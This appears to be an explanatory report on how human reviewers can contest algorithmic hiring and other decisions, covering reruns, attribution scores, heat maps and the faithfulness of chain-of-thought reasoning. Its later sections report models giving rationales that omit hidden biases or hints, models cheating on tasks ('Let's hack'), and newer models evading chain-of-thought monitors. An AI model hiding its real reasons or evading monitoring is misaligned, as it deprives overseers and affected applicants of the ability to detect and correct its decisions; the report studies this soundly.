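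The bail study suggests that whether judges improve on the algorithm by overruling it depends on the kind of evidence they use. All the judges had information that the algorithm did not use. In a survey, those who had beaten the algorithm said they concentrated on matters such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Those who had done worse seemed to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. They also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The hiring managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* may also have given weight to the wrong evidence, since the low-scoring ("red") applicants they chose left sooner than better-scoring ones they had passed over and hired later.

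People are also bad at judging when their own information is worth using. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was valuable and too little when it was not.

Even a reviewer with good evidence may decide it is safer not to act on it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) gives the example of a judge who has private information that a defendant is low-risk but still follows a recommendation to detain, for fear of the repercussions if the release goes badly. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to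 the recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. The payroll manager is similarly unlikely to be blamed for confirming Marta's rejection, but may face awkward questions if they invite an applicant who scored 48 and the interview goes badly.

The manager might learn from a call to Owen's last employer that he is excellent, and could then invite him. But the tool would still deduct six points from everyone else with a gap.

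### Comparing similar cases

Nobody could have proved from a single round of Wilson's experiment that a candidate lost out because of race, because the evidence was in the pattern across many rounds. The payroll employer could look for a similar pattern in its 1,000 results.

Suppose 100 of the applicants have a gap of more than a year. The tool recommends rejecting 92 of them, compared with 708 (79%) of the other 900. People with gaps may have less experience, so a fairer comparison would include only applicants who have the certificate and between three and four years' experience. Suppose that, within this group, the tool passes 4 of the 20 applicants with gaps (20%) and 36 of the 60 without (60%). Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Something else about the two sets of applicants might still explain it, but the employer would have good reason to question the software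 company.

The choice of what counts as similar can hide the fault. If the employer compared Owen only with people who had the same length of *unbroken* employment, those people would have much less experience in total, and his deduction might go unnoticed. Comparison also misses one-off errors and faults that affect everyone alike, such as a threshold that is too high for the job.

Comparing Owen with just one other applicant gives much weaker evidence. A manager who finds someone with the same certificate, similar experience, no gap and a score of 63 has a useful lead, but the two applications will differ in dozens of other ways.

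### Resubmitting the file with one fact changed

Resubmission removes those other differences, because both versions describe the same person. Wilson and colleagues used a related method to decide how biased their simulated AI should be. They gave résumés names and club memberships that suggested different racial groups, then ran them through three real language models. For high-status jobs, white candidates got 83.5% of the top places when the alternative was a Black candidate, compared with the 50% they would have got under equal treatment.

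To test Owen's score, the manager should first resubmit his application unchanged. If the score varies between 54 and 60, the manager will have to run each version many times and compare the averages.

To remove the gap, the manager can move Owen's earlier jobs and qualifications fourteen months later, so that the gap closes and every job keeps its original length. This is better than making one of his jobs fourteen months longer, which would also give him more experience, so some of the increase in his score might be legitimate. If the score rises to 63 after the dates are moved, the gap had lowered it by six points. Because the employer's instruction is to ignore gaps, Owen then has a process challenge, even though nobody has explained how the tool works.

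A score that doesn't change is less informative. Suppose the tool deducts six points for a gap or for frequent job changes, but still only six if an applicant has both. If Owen had both, his score would stay at 57 when only the gap was removed. A manager who sees only "reject" would also miss a rise from 50 to 56 if both scores lead to rejection. Other details in the file may also suggest the fact that was changed. For example, someone who changes only the name on a résumé may leave in a student society that suggests the same ethnicity.

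A reviewer still has to guess which fact affected the recommendation. A manager could test each of the twenty or so dates, jobs and qualifications in an application, but not every possible wording of the covering letter.

### Does a challenge need reasons?

Some writers think a system's proven accuracy can justify relying on it, even if nobody can explain its results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. He prefers careful testing of a system's accuracy at a specific task to a general requirement to explain it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021) that existing explanation methods are too unreliable to justify decisions about individual patients,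 and they also recommend thorough validation.

Others think that people cannot properly contest a decision without an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests in institutions that have power over them. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people need information about a decision to challenge it effectively. Ljungholm (2026) discusses a Dutch welfare-fraud system and a British visa tool, and writes that because such systems are opaque, "the right to be heard becomes an empty formality".

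The argument from accuracy works fairly well for outcome challenges. If the tool is right about 90% of the rejections it recommends, the manager has good reason to trust it when nothing in the file points the other way. That accuracy is no reason to confirm Marta's rejection, because her certificate is evidence about her particular case. A doctor can likewise prescribe a drug without knowing how it works, and still stop it when the patient reacts badly. However, reviewers may pay less attention to a system they know to be accurate. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. The effect came from the more experienced recruiters.

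Accuracy is the wrong test for process challenges. In the Commission's experiment, the generic hiring model was right in 91.3% of cases and the fair one in 84.5%, so an employer who chose on accuracy alone would have picked the discriminatory one. In Wilson's experiment, an AI that always preferred the white candidates would have lost no accuracy, because the four serious candidates were equally qualified. London and Ghassemi's group were writing about medicine, where a patient mostly wants the diagnosis to be right. Job applicants also have a claim not to lose points for something the employer has ruled out as a criterion. Validation could cover this if the tester compared results for people with and without gaps, but that would test more than accuracy.

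By contrast, the argument that contesting a decision requires an explanation is too sweeping for outcome challenges like Marta's, but much more convincing for Owen. He could talk for an hour at a hearing about his payroll experience without addressing the six points, and Ljungholm's phrase would describe that hearing well.

But the explanation doesn't have to come from the system. If the result of a rerun counts as an explanation, Vredenburgh, Kaminski and Urban are right that Owen needs one. He has no access to the employer's software, so somebody at the company has to run the test and tell him the result.

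## Using factor explanations to find errors

The software company could also run such tests itself and show the results beside each score. The manager would see Owen's six-point deduction without having to guess that the gap was worth testing. Such displays are called factor explanations, and researchers have tested many times whether people who see them catch more wrong decisions.

### Points, heat maps and "you would have passed if"

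*Attribution scores* divide a model's output among its inputs, like the points in Owen's factor list. His starting value of 35 is the average score for all applicants. The points are harder to calculate when the inputs interact. Suppose the tool gives 35 when it has none of Owen's details, 51 when it has only his certificate, 39 when it has only his experience, and 63 when it has both. (The software fills in missing details with other applicants' values.) The certificate adds 16 points if it is included first and 24 if it is included after the experience.

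A widely used method called SHAP takes the average over every possible order. The certificate gets (16 + 24) ÷ 2 = 20 points, and the experience gets (4 + 12) ÷ 2 = 8. If the gap costs six points wherever it comes in the order, the total is 35 + 20 + 8 − 6 = 57. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

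φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here φᵢ is the number of points for fact *i*, *n* is the number of facts, and S is any group of facts without *i*. The last bracket is the change in score when *i* is added to S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before *i*. The points always add up to the score. Software can calculate them exactly for models built from decision trees.

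The points show why Owen's score differs from the average, but not whether 57 is fair or whether the employer allows each factor. The gap is the smallest of Owen's three factors, but it put him below 60, and a screen that listed only the two largest would leave it out. A factor's label can also mislead the manager. If the developer had supplied the tool with "months employed in the last five years", the deduction would appear under that name, and the manager might take it for a fair judgment of experience.

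A heat map colours the areas of an image that most influenced the output. One common method, Grad-CAM, measures how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on the patterns the network detected in each area, and overlays the result on the scan as coarse patches. The map shows which areas mattered, but not which of their features did. A bright patch over a rib could reflect a fracture, the density of the bone, or a marker the radiographer left on the film.

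Software produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for a small change to the input that reverses the outcome. Several changes may do this, as with Owen's experience and his employment gap, so somebody has to decide which to display. Developers often restrict the search to things an applicant can still change. That makes sense if the aim is to help Owen apply again, but the search would never show his employment gap because it is in the past. A manager looking for forbidden factors needs a search that includes facts an applicant can't change.

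### Clinicians who saw a biased model

A line reading "employment gap: −6" should be enough for Owen's manager to spot the error, since the manager knows that the employer told the developer to ignore gaps. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested something similar in medicine in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

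The clinicians saw predictions from a standard model for three of the patients and from a deliberately biased model for another three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the patients over 80.

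Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The difference between those two losses was not significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heat maps. Heat maps may therefore have helped a little, but they almost certainly did not recover all the lost accuracy.

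The clinicians had to infer from a bright patch over the bones that the model was using age. Sarah Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating". Owen's manager would have an easier task, because the factor would be named in words and there would be a clear instruction not to use it. But people may not act on even a clear warning. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, professionals followed the AI about as often when they knew that it used gender and nationality.

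Newer medical studies have not overturned the 2023 result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but this further gain was small enough to be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

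*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of clinicians identifying genetic syndromes from photographs, offers more hopeful evidence. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians' confidence fell by 0.154 on the study's scale with explanations and by 0.056 without them. But the margins of error were large, and a small loss of confidence may not change a diagnosis. *HyRA-CXR*, a 2026 paper on classifying chest X-rays, notes that very few studies have tested whether such explanations help radiologists detect errors.

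### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

The best-known earlier experiment outside medicine suggests why explanations often fail to help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that nobody could do well by simply following it. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually a set of highlighted words and for the logic questions was a short argument written by an expert.

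On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% with highlights added. The explanations changed people's decisions, but the changes cancelled out. On both beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, if a review opens with praise but ends in disappointment, and the AI wrongly calls it positive and highlights the opening, a hurried reader may stop there.

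Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer. People became less likely to accept recommendations that the AI was unsure about, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Contrary to the general pattern, explanations for book reviews raised accuracy on the AI's wrong recommendations by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

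*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

People's skill at the task did make a difference. In one set of experiments described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, an employer might gain more by choosing a manager who knows payroll work than by buying a better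 explanation display.

The same researchers' 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone, now by 0.35 standard deviations. This time, though, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone, which appears at first to revise the earlier finding.

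People could have made those gains without catching more of the AI's errors. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time and accepts everything from a tool that is right 80% of the time gains 20 percentage points without catching any mistakes. If explanations make people agree with the AI more, and the AI is usually better than they are, we would expect larger gains. The comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

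Recent experiments that measure responses to right and wrong advice separately fit this reading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the used-car study, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people caught no more of the wrong advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that no explanation format suited everyone. Text explanations led people without AI experience to switch to a wrong suggestion in 73.3% of cases. Among people with AI experience, bar charts misled more often (59.0%) than text (36.9%).

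A study can also produce a favourable result because it includes no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit but tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so any increase in agreement with the advice would look like an improvement.

### Turning the points into sentences

Many managers would find a column of SHAP figures hard to read, so developers have started using language models to turn the figures into prose. A system called Explingo uses one language model to write the account and another to grade it. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) reports that people preferred such accounts to charts in a study of 20 users, but that the language model needed worked examples to write accurate, complete and concise ones.

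Prose seems to help people understand the model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests of a similar system, XAIStories. Users found its accounts more convincing than the bare SHAP figures in 93% of cases, and their understanding of the model's reasoning tended to improve greatly. The accounts did not change how often users' decisions agreed with the AI's. The paper's own experiment, with 320 people, used explanations that a language model wrote directly instead of translating attribution scores. These explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong predictions, without improving accuracy.

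Lukassen and colleagues tested SHAP scores translated into prose on five tasks, using forecasts of a household's electricity consumption. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of them. On the task of judging how far off each forecast was, readers were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP figures and the model's general performance statistics, and 39.2% of the time with the prose added, a difference well within chance. When the researchers gave the model unusual data that made its forecasts unreliable, readers with the prose were less able to notice.

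That experiment used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. Its result is weak evidence of how a payroll manager would react, but it is a reason to test such prose on human reviewers before relying on it.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

However, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong advice. In their five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was right 80% of the time recommended an exit. Some people saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

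On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Solving a maze of that size takes a long time, but checking whether a path crosses a wall is quick. When the researchers gave the path in words ("left, up, right..."), it was tedious to follow and helped no more than the recommendation alone. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

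Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this view, explanations often fail because reading them takes about as much work as doing the task. But the mazes were an unusually favourable test, because the explanation for every wrong recommendation contained a visible mistake.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves individual decisions only so far as it lets the reader verify the answer. A list of factors usually doesn't, for two reasons. First, the AI may reach a wrong answer for a believable reason, so nothing on the list looks odd. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a 2025 checklist for medical AI, similarly warns that the main factors behind right and wrong predictions may overlap. Second, the AI may reach a right answer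 for a bad reason, and a reader who notices the bad reason may wrongly reject the answer. Even a reader who avoids that mistake has to work out the case from the beginning.

### Which screening tasks should benefit

If Fok and Weld are right, the benefit depends less on the type of explanation than on what the reviewer can check with it:

| Question for the reviewer | What the explanation provides | Expected benefit |
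|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant have the certificate? | The page where the tool found it | Large if the file is long |
| Does the applicant have three years' experience? | The dates that the tool counted | Some |
| Does the X-ray show pneumonia? | A heat map | Some, if the reviewer can recognise what is in the bright area |
| Will the applicant do well in the job? | Points for each factor | Little or none |

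Rejections are harder to verify than acceptances. Fok and Weld point out that a valid path proves a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove it has none. Similarly, a highlighted certificate proves an applicant has one, while "no certificate found" leaves the manager to search the whole file. A list of the attachments the tool had failed to read would help Marta's manager more.

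Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tests where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the 24 where it did not, 21 showed no such gain, and in the other three people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the tests themselves after the results were published. They put Bansal's logic questions among the 24, although a careful reader could check the expert's argument. They also counted a quiz experiment among the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed it among studies in which the AI would have done better alone.

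Later studies are a fairer test, since Fok and Weld could not have fitted their argument to them. Explanations did not help people judge a used car's price or a student's exam result, which nobody can confirm from a paragraph of reasons. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied a task that allowed verification. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, with the AI's two source documents a click away. People overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they also saw an explanation.

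People who saw written explanations used the documents less, although they returned to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed. This only partly supports the argument, because it shows what people thought was useful, which may not be what helped them catch errors. In the medium-sized mazes, the path made verification possible but produced no clear benefit. This suggests that checking probably has to be much easier than doing the task before reviewers change how they work.

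The argument holds up fairly well for Marta's case but does not cover Owen's, because a manager can't verify from any document that 57 is the right score for a borderline applicant. Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to a single decision, which fits challenges to an outcome but not a challenge to the process like Owen's. They exclude audits and legal compliance from their argument and think explanations may be more useful there.

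The CLIX-M checklist recommends pooling factors over many cases to look for bias, and the payroll employer could do the same with attribution scores. If the tool deducted about six points from most of the 100 applicants with long gaps, the employer would have a strong case against the software as well as against one rejection. The employer could also rerun the applications of anyone who lost six points for a gap and scored between 54 and 59, to confirm that they would have reached the threshold without the deduction.

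## Checking whether written reasoning is what produced the decision

A screening tool built on a language model can give written reasons instead of attribution scores. Suppose the payroll employer switches to one. The manager's screen shows "reject" beside Owen's name, with a paragraph about his limited experience that doesn't mention his fourteen-month gap. The gap may have played no part in the decision, or it may have affected the decision and been left out of the explanation. The manager can't tell which from the paragraph alone.

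### Three texts that can look the same

A paragraph of written reasoning could be the chain of thought the model wrote while working out its answer, a summary of that chain of thought, or a rationale the model wrote after it had decided. A software company could label any of them "reasoning".

A rationale written afterwards can describe a method that the model never used. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the sum of "something near 36" and something near 60, while other parts did more exact arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

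Even when the chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer, the final answer often omits it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When a hint had changed the answer, a keyword search found some reference to it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A keyword search is crude because it counts a word like "professor" wherever it appears, even if the model isn't acknowledging the hint's influence. But the gap is so large that an employer who keeps only the final answers is probably discarding most of the useful admissions.

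The text the manager sees depends partly on whose model it is. Young tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, and could record their chains of thought in full. With the leading closed models, an employer can expect a summary at best. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose, and urged developers to give "raw, unsummarised reasoning traces" to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. They did not include ordinary customers. Developers have reasons to withhold this text, because rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. But several developers have given raw chains of thought, under agreed terms, to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, for a pilot risk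 assessment.

Even if the chain of thought mentions the gap once in 900 words, a three-sentence summary may well leave it out.

### Changing a cue and reading the text

Researchers can check any of these texts with a *cue test*. They add or change something that should not matter, then see whether the decision changes and whether the text mentions what they altered.

Suppose the employer runs 200 applications through the tool, then runs them again with only the names changed, and 24 decisions flip. Some of those would have flipped anyway, because language models generate text partly at random and can decide the same file differently from one run to the next. To estimate how many, the employer also reruns the 200 files unchanged, and 4 decisions flip. That leaves about 20 flips due to the name.

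Someone then reads the reasons given in the 24 flipped cases and finds that 5 of them mention the name as a factor. The written reasons therefore mention the name in at most 5 of about 20 name-related flips, or a quarter. The share may be lower, because some of the 5 mentions may be in flips that would have happened anyway.

Four is a small number to subtract, however, and chance could plausibly account for one to ten flips in a batch of this size. The name would then be responsible for 14 to 23 flips, and the ceiling on disclosure would be between 22% and 36%. Rerunning the unchanged files several more times would narrow these ranges.

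The person reading the text also needs a rule for what counts as a mention. Models often begin by restating the whole file, so "Applicant: Owen, payroll assistant" should not count as disclosing that the name mattered. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) counted a factor as mentioned only if the model actively used it in its reasoning.

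They also explain why the test cannot settle a single decision. Suppose the employer runs Owen's file 100 times as he sent it and 100 times with the gap closed. The tool rejects him 90 times with the gap and 30 times without. Bürger and colleagues calculate the smallest share of rejections that the gap must have influenced:

R = (0.90 − 0.30) ÷ 0.90 = 67%

The gap made the difference in 60 of the 90 rejections. If the text gives the gap as a reason in only 6 of the 90, it discloses at most a tenth of the cases in which the gap counted. Nobody can tell whether the rejection the employer actually sent is one of the 60. This hardly matters for Owen's process challenge, because a forbidden factor has tripled his chance of rejection.

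### How often the text mentions the cue

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. They put worked examples in the prompt and arranged the options so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and according to Barez and colleagues the explanations never mentioned the pattern. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

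Those models wrote out steps because the prompt told them to. Developers later trained *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before answering, which might have made the text a more honest account of how they reached the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily a more honest one.

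Young's own test was much larger, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Young counted a hint as influential if the answer changed to the one the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times. An AI judge found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often.

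Much of the gap between these rates and Anthropic's far lower ones probably comes from differences in the tests. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, compared with Anthropic's 39%, and Barez and colleagues cite another study that found 59%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the tests. When Young classified the same chains of thought a second way, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. The employer therefore learns very little from a software company's advertised "disclosure rate" unless the company also describes the test.

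Acknowledgment rates also varied by type of hint: 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. A high rate for one hint therefore doesn't imply a high rate for another, and none of these hints resembles a career gap.

Hiring decisions are closer to what the manager needs. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested factors that might affect the decisions, and software produced two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. When the two versions received different decisions, the researchers recorded which one the decisions favoured, since random differences should favour each version about equally. They did not rerun unchanged applications. They reported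 a factor as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect and the written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decisions differed.

In hiring, five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women, and five had one for applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. The differences were mostly three to five percentage points. Wilson and colleagues had found a strong preference for white candidates in other models, so an employer can't assume the direction of a bias before testing for it.

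Written reasoning can be accurate and still omit what caused the decision. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, saying that the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where changing the sentence about religion changed the decision.

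Like the manager's own reruns, the method finds only the factors that somebody thinks to test. A changed name can also suggest more than one thing about a person. But the models openly cited many of the factors that affected their decisions, so those factors did not count as hidden. When the researchers tested the method by planting secret biases in a model, the method found 85% of them.

If a manager asked the tool whether it counted the gap, a "yes" would be worth following up, but it would not prove that the gap had affected Owen's result. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested 11 models that rarely mentioned hints unprompted but acknowledged them when asked. When the models were required to report hints, they also reported some that did not exist.

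### When the model has to write out its steps

A chain of thought should be more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the usual design of language model, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each word the model writes. A calculation with more steps than there are layers has to go through the text, which the model uses as working memory and which people can read by default. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning, but only because it tends to, and the text may omit the parts that matter.

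A 2025 experiment by Emmons and colleagues supported this. Models that needed written reasoning disclosed almost everything the researchers were looking for. Bürger and colleagues found an important exception. They asked models to choose among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, and analysed cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without writing anything first, so the text was clearly necessary. Yet in one model the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the text almost never gave it as a reason.

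Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had worked out the laboratory values in writing and then adjusted the result for the patient's sex without saying so. They took chains of thought written without information about the patient's sex and inserted that information just before the answer. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect, so sex must have influenced the result mostly while the model was working through the steps. They suspect that the text becomes reliable only when a factor itself takes many consecutive steps to work out. Their models were fairly small, and larger ones might behave differently.

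Screening a payroll application involves some factors that take calculation and some that don't. Adding up Owen's experience across several overlapping jobs takes some calculation, so the text may well show which dates the model counted. Marking him down for a gap, or for his name, takes none. The text is therefore likely to be most informative about facts the manager could check against the file anyway, and least informative about forbidden factors.

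An employer can test how much its tool relies on written reasoning by making it answer without writing any first. If most of the 1,000 results stay the same, the model could have reached them without the reasoning shown to the manager. This is quite likely when the only possible answers are "interview" and "reject". Bürger and colleagues chose tasks with between 10 and 48 possible answers, partly so that a model would seldom guess correctly.

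Newer models depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Davies and Bearman add that, according to OpenAI, the range of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought has "greatly expanded". Google DeepMind likewise described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its written reasoning was still legible. These were tests for sabotage and cheating, sometimes run after telling the model to evade detection, so they don't provide a disclosure rate for hiring. But they are a reason to repeat the cue test whenever the software company changes the model.

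The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that developers can train models to write more informative chains of thought, but it is not yet clear how well the improvement lasts through further training.

### Whether it counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They count one as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and it leaves out nothing that affected the answer. Chains of thought can fail each test. For example, a model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct figure of 13 in the next line without mentioning the change. Someone following the written steps would get a different answer. Barez and colleagues think such failures will be hard to eliminate, because a network computes many things in parallel and a text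 can follow only one line of argument. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that chains of thought are incomplete but want developers to preserve them. Models that cheat on a task have often written phrases like "Let's hack", and an automated monitor that reads the text can catch misbehaviour that the models' actions alone would not reveal. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) takes a similar view. It examines whether the text contains enough information for monitoring in practice, and compares the text to a scratchpad that helps the model do its work, rather than a full account of that work.

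Another objection to Barez's position concerns the cue test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a text which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, and that disclosure reaches 90% in some settings when models have room to write more. This is a fair point about what the test measures, since a model that leaves out the gap has not necessarily invented its remarks about experience. But an incomplete text does not help Owen if it omits the only part he could challenge.

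The two sides agree on most of the evidence but have different uses in mind. A monitor that catches a third of the cheating among thousands of runs is useful, and the payroll employer could use chains of thought the same way. If the employer searched 1,000 of them for the word "gap" and found ten that counted a gap against the applicant, it would have good reason to examine every rejection of someone with a gap. Korbak's argument supports that search. But a manager deciding whether one rejection was proper needs to know that the text leaves out nothing important, and Barez's criticism is right about that use. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write its reasoning down.

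### What a stated reason proves, and what silence proves

If the tool's reasoning includes the statement that Owen's gap "raises concerns about commitment", the manager should hold the rejection and have the file rerun with the gap closed. The statement is good evidence that the tool considered a factor it was supposed to ignore, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can discuss something that made no difference to the result. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, often brought up applicants' backgrounds and in loan cases sometimes dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a dismissal isn't conclusive either. In both cases, the rerun tests whether the factor affected the result.

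The manager can check a permitted reason, such as limited experience, against the application. Even if the reason is true, the manager should also compare similar applicants. In the loan example, the remark about debt was accurate, and only the second application showed that the same debt did not always lead to rejection.

How much the manager can conclude from a text that doesn't mention the gap depends on the disclosure rate. Suppose the gap decided 20 of 100 rejections of people with gaps. If the texts disclose a quarter of those cases, 5 texts mention the gap and 95 do not. The gap still decided 15 of those 95 rejections, or 16%. The manager would have put the chance at 20% before reading anything, so a text that doesn't mention the gap barely changes the odds. If the texts disclosed 90% of such cases, the gap would have decided only 2 of the 82 rejections whose texts don't mention it,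 and the manager could reasonably be reassured by its absence.

The employer can find out which of these figures is closer to the truth only by running the cue test on career gaps with its own applications and the model version it uses. It also has to measure the text the manager sees, because a 90% rate in the full chain of thought doesn't help a manager who sees a summary that leaves out the gap.

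## How written reasoning changes a reviewer's judgment

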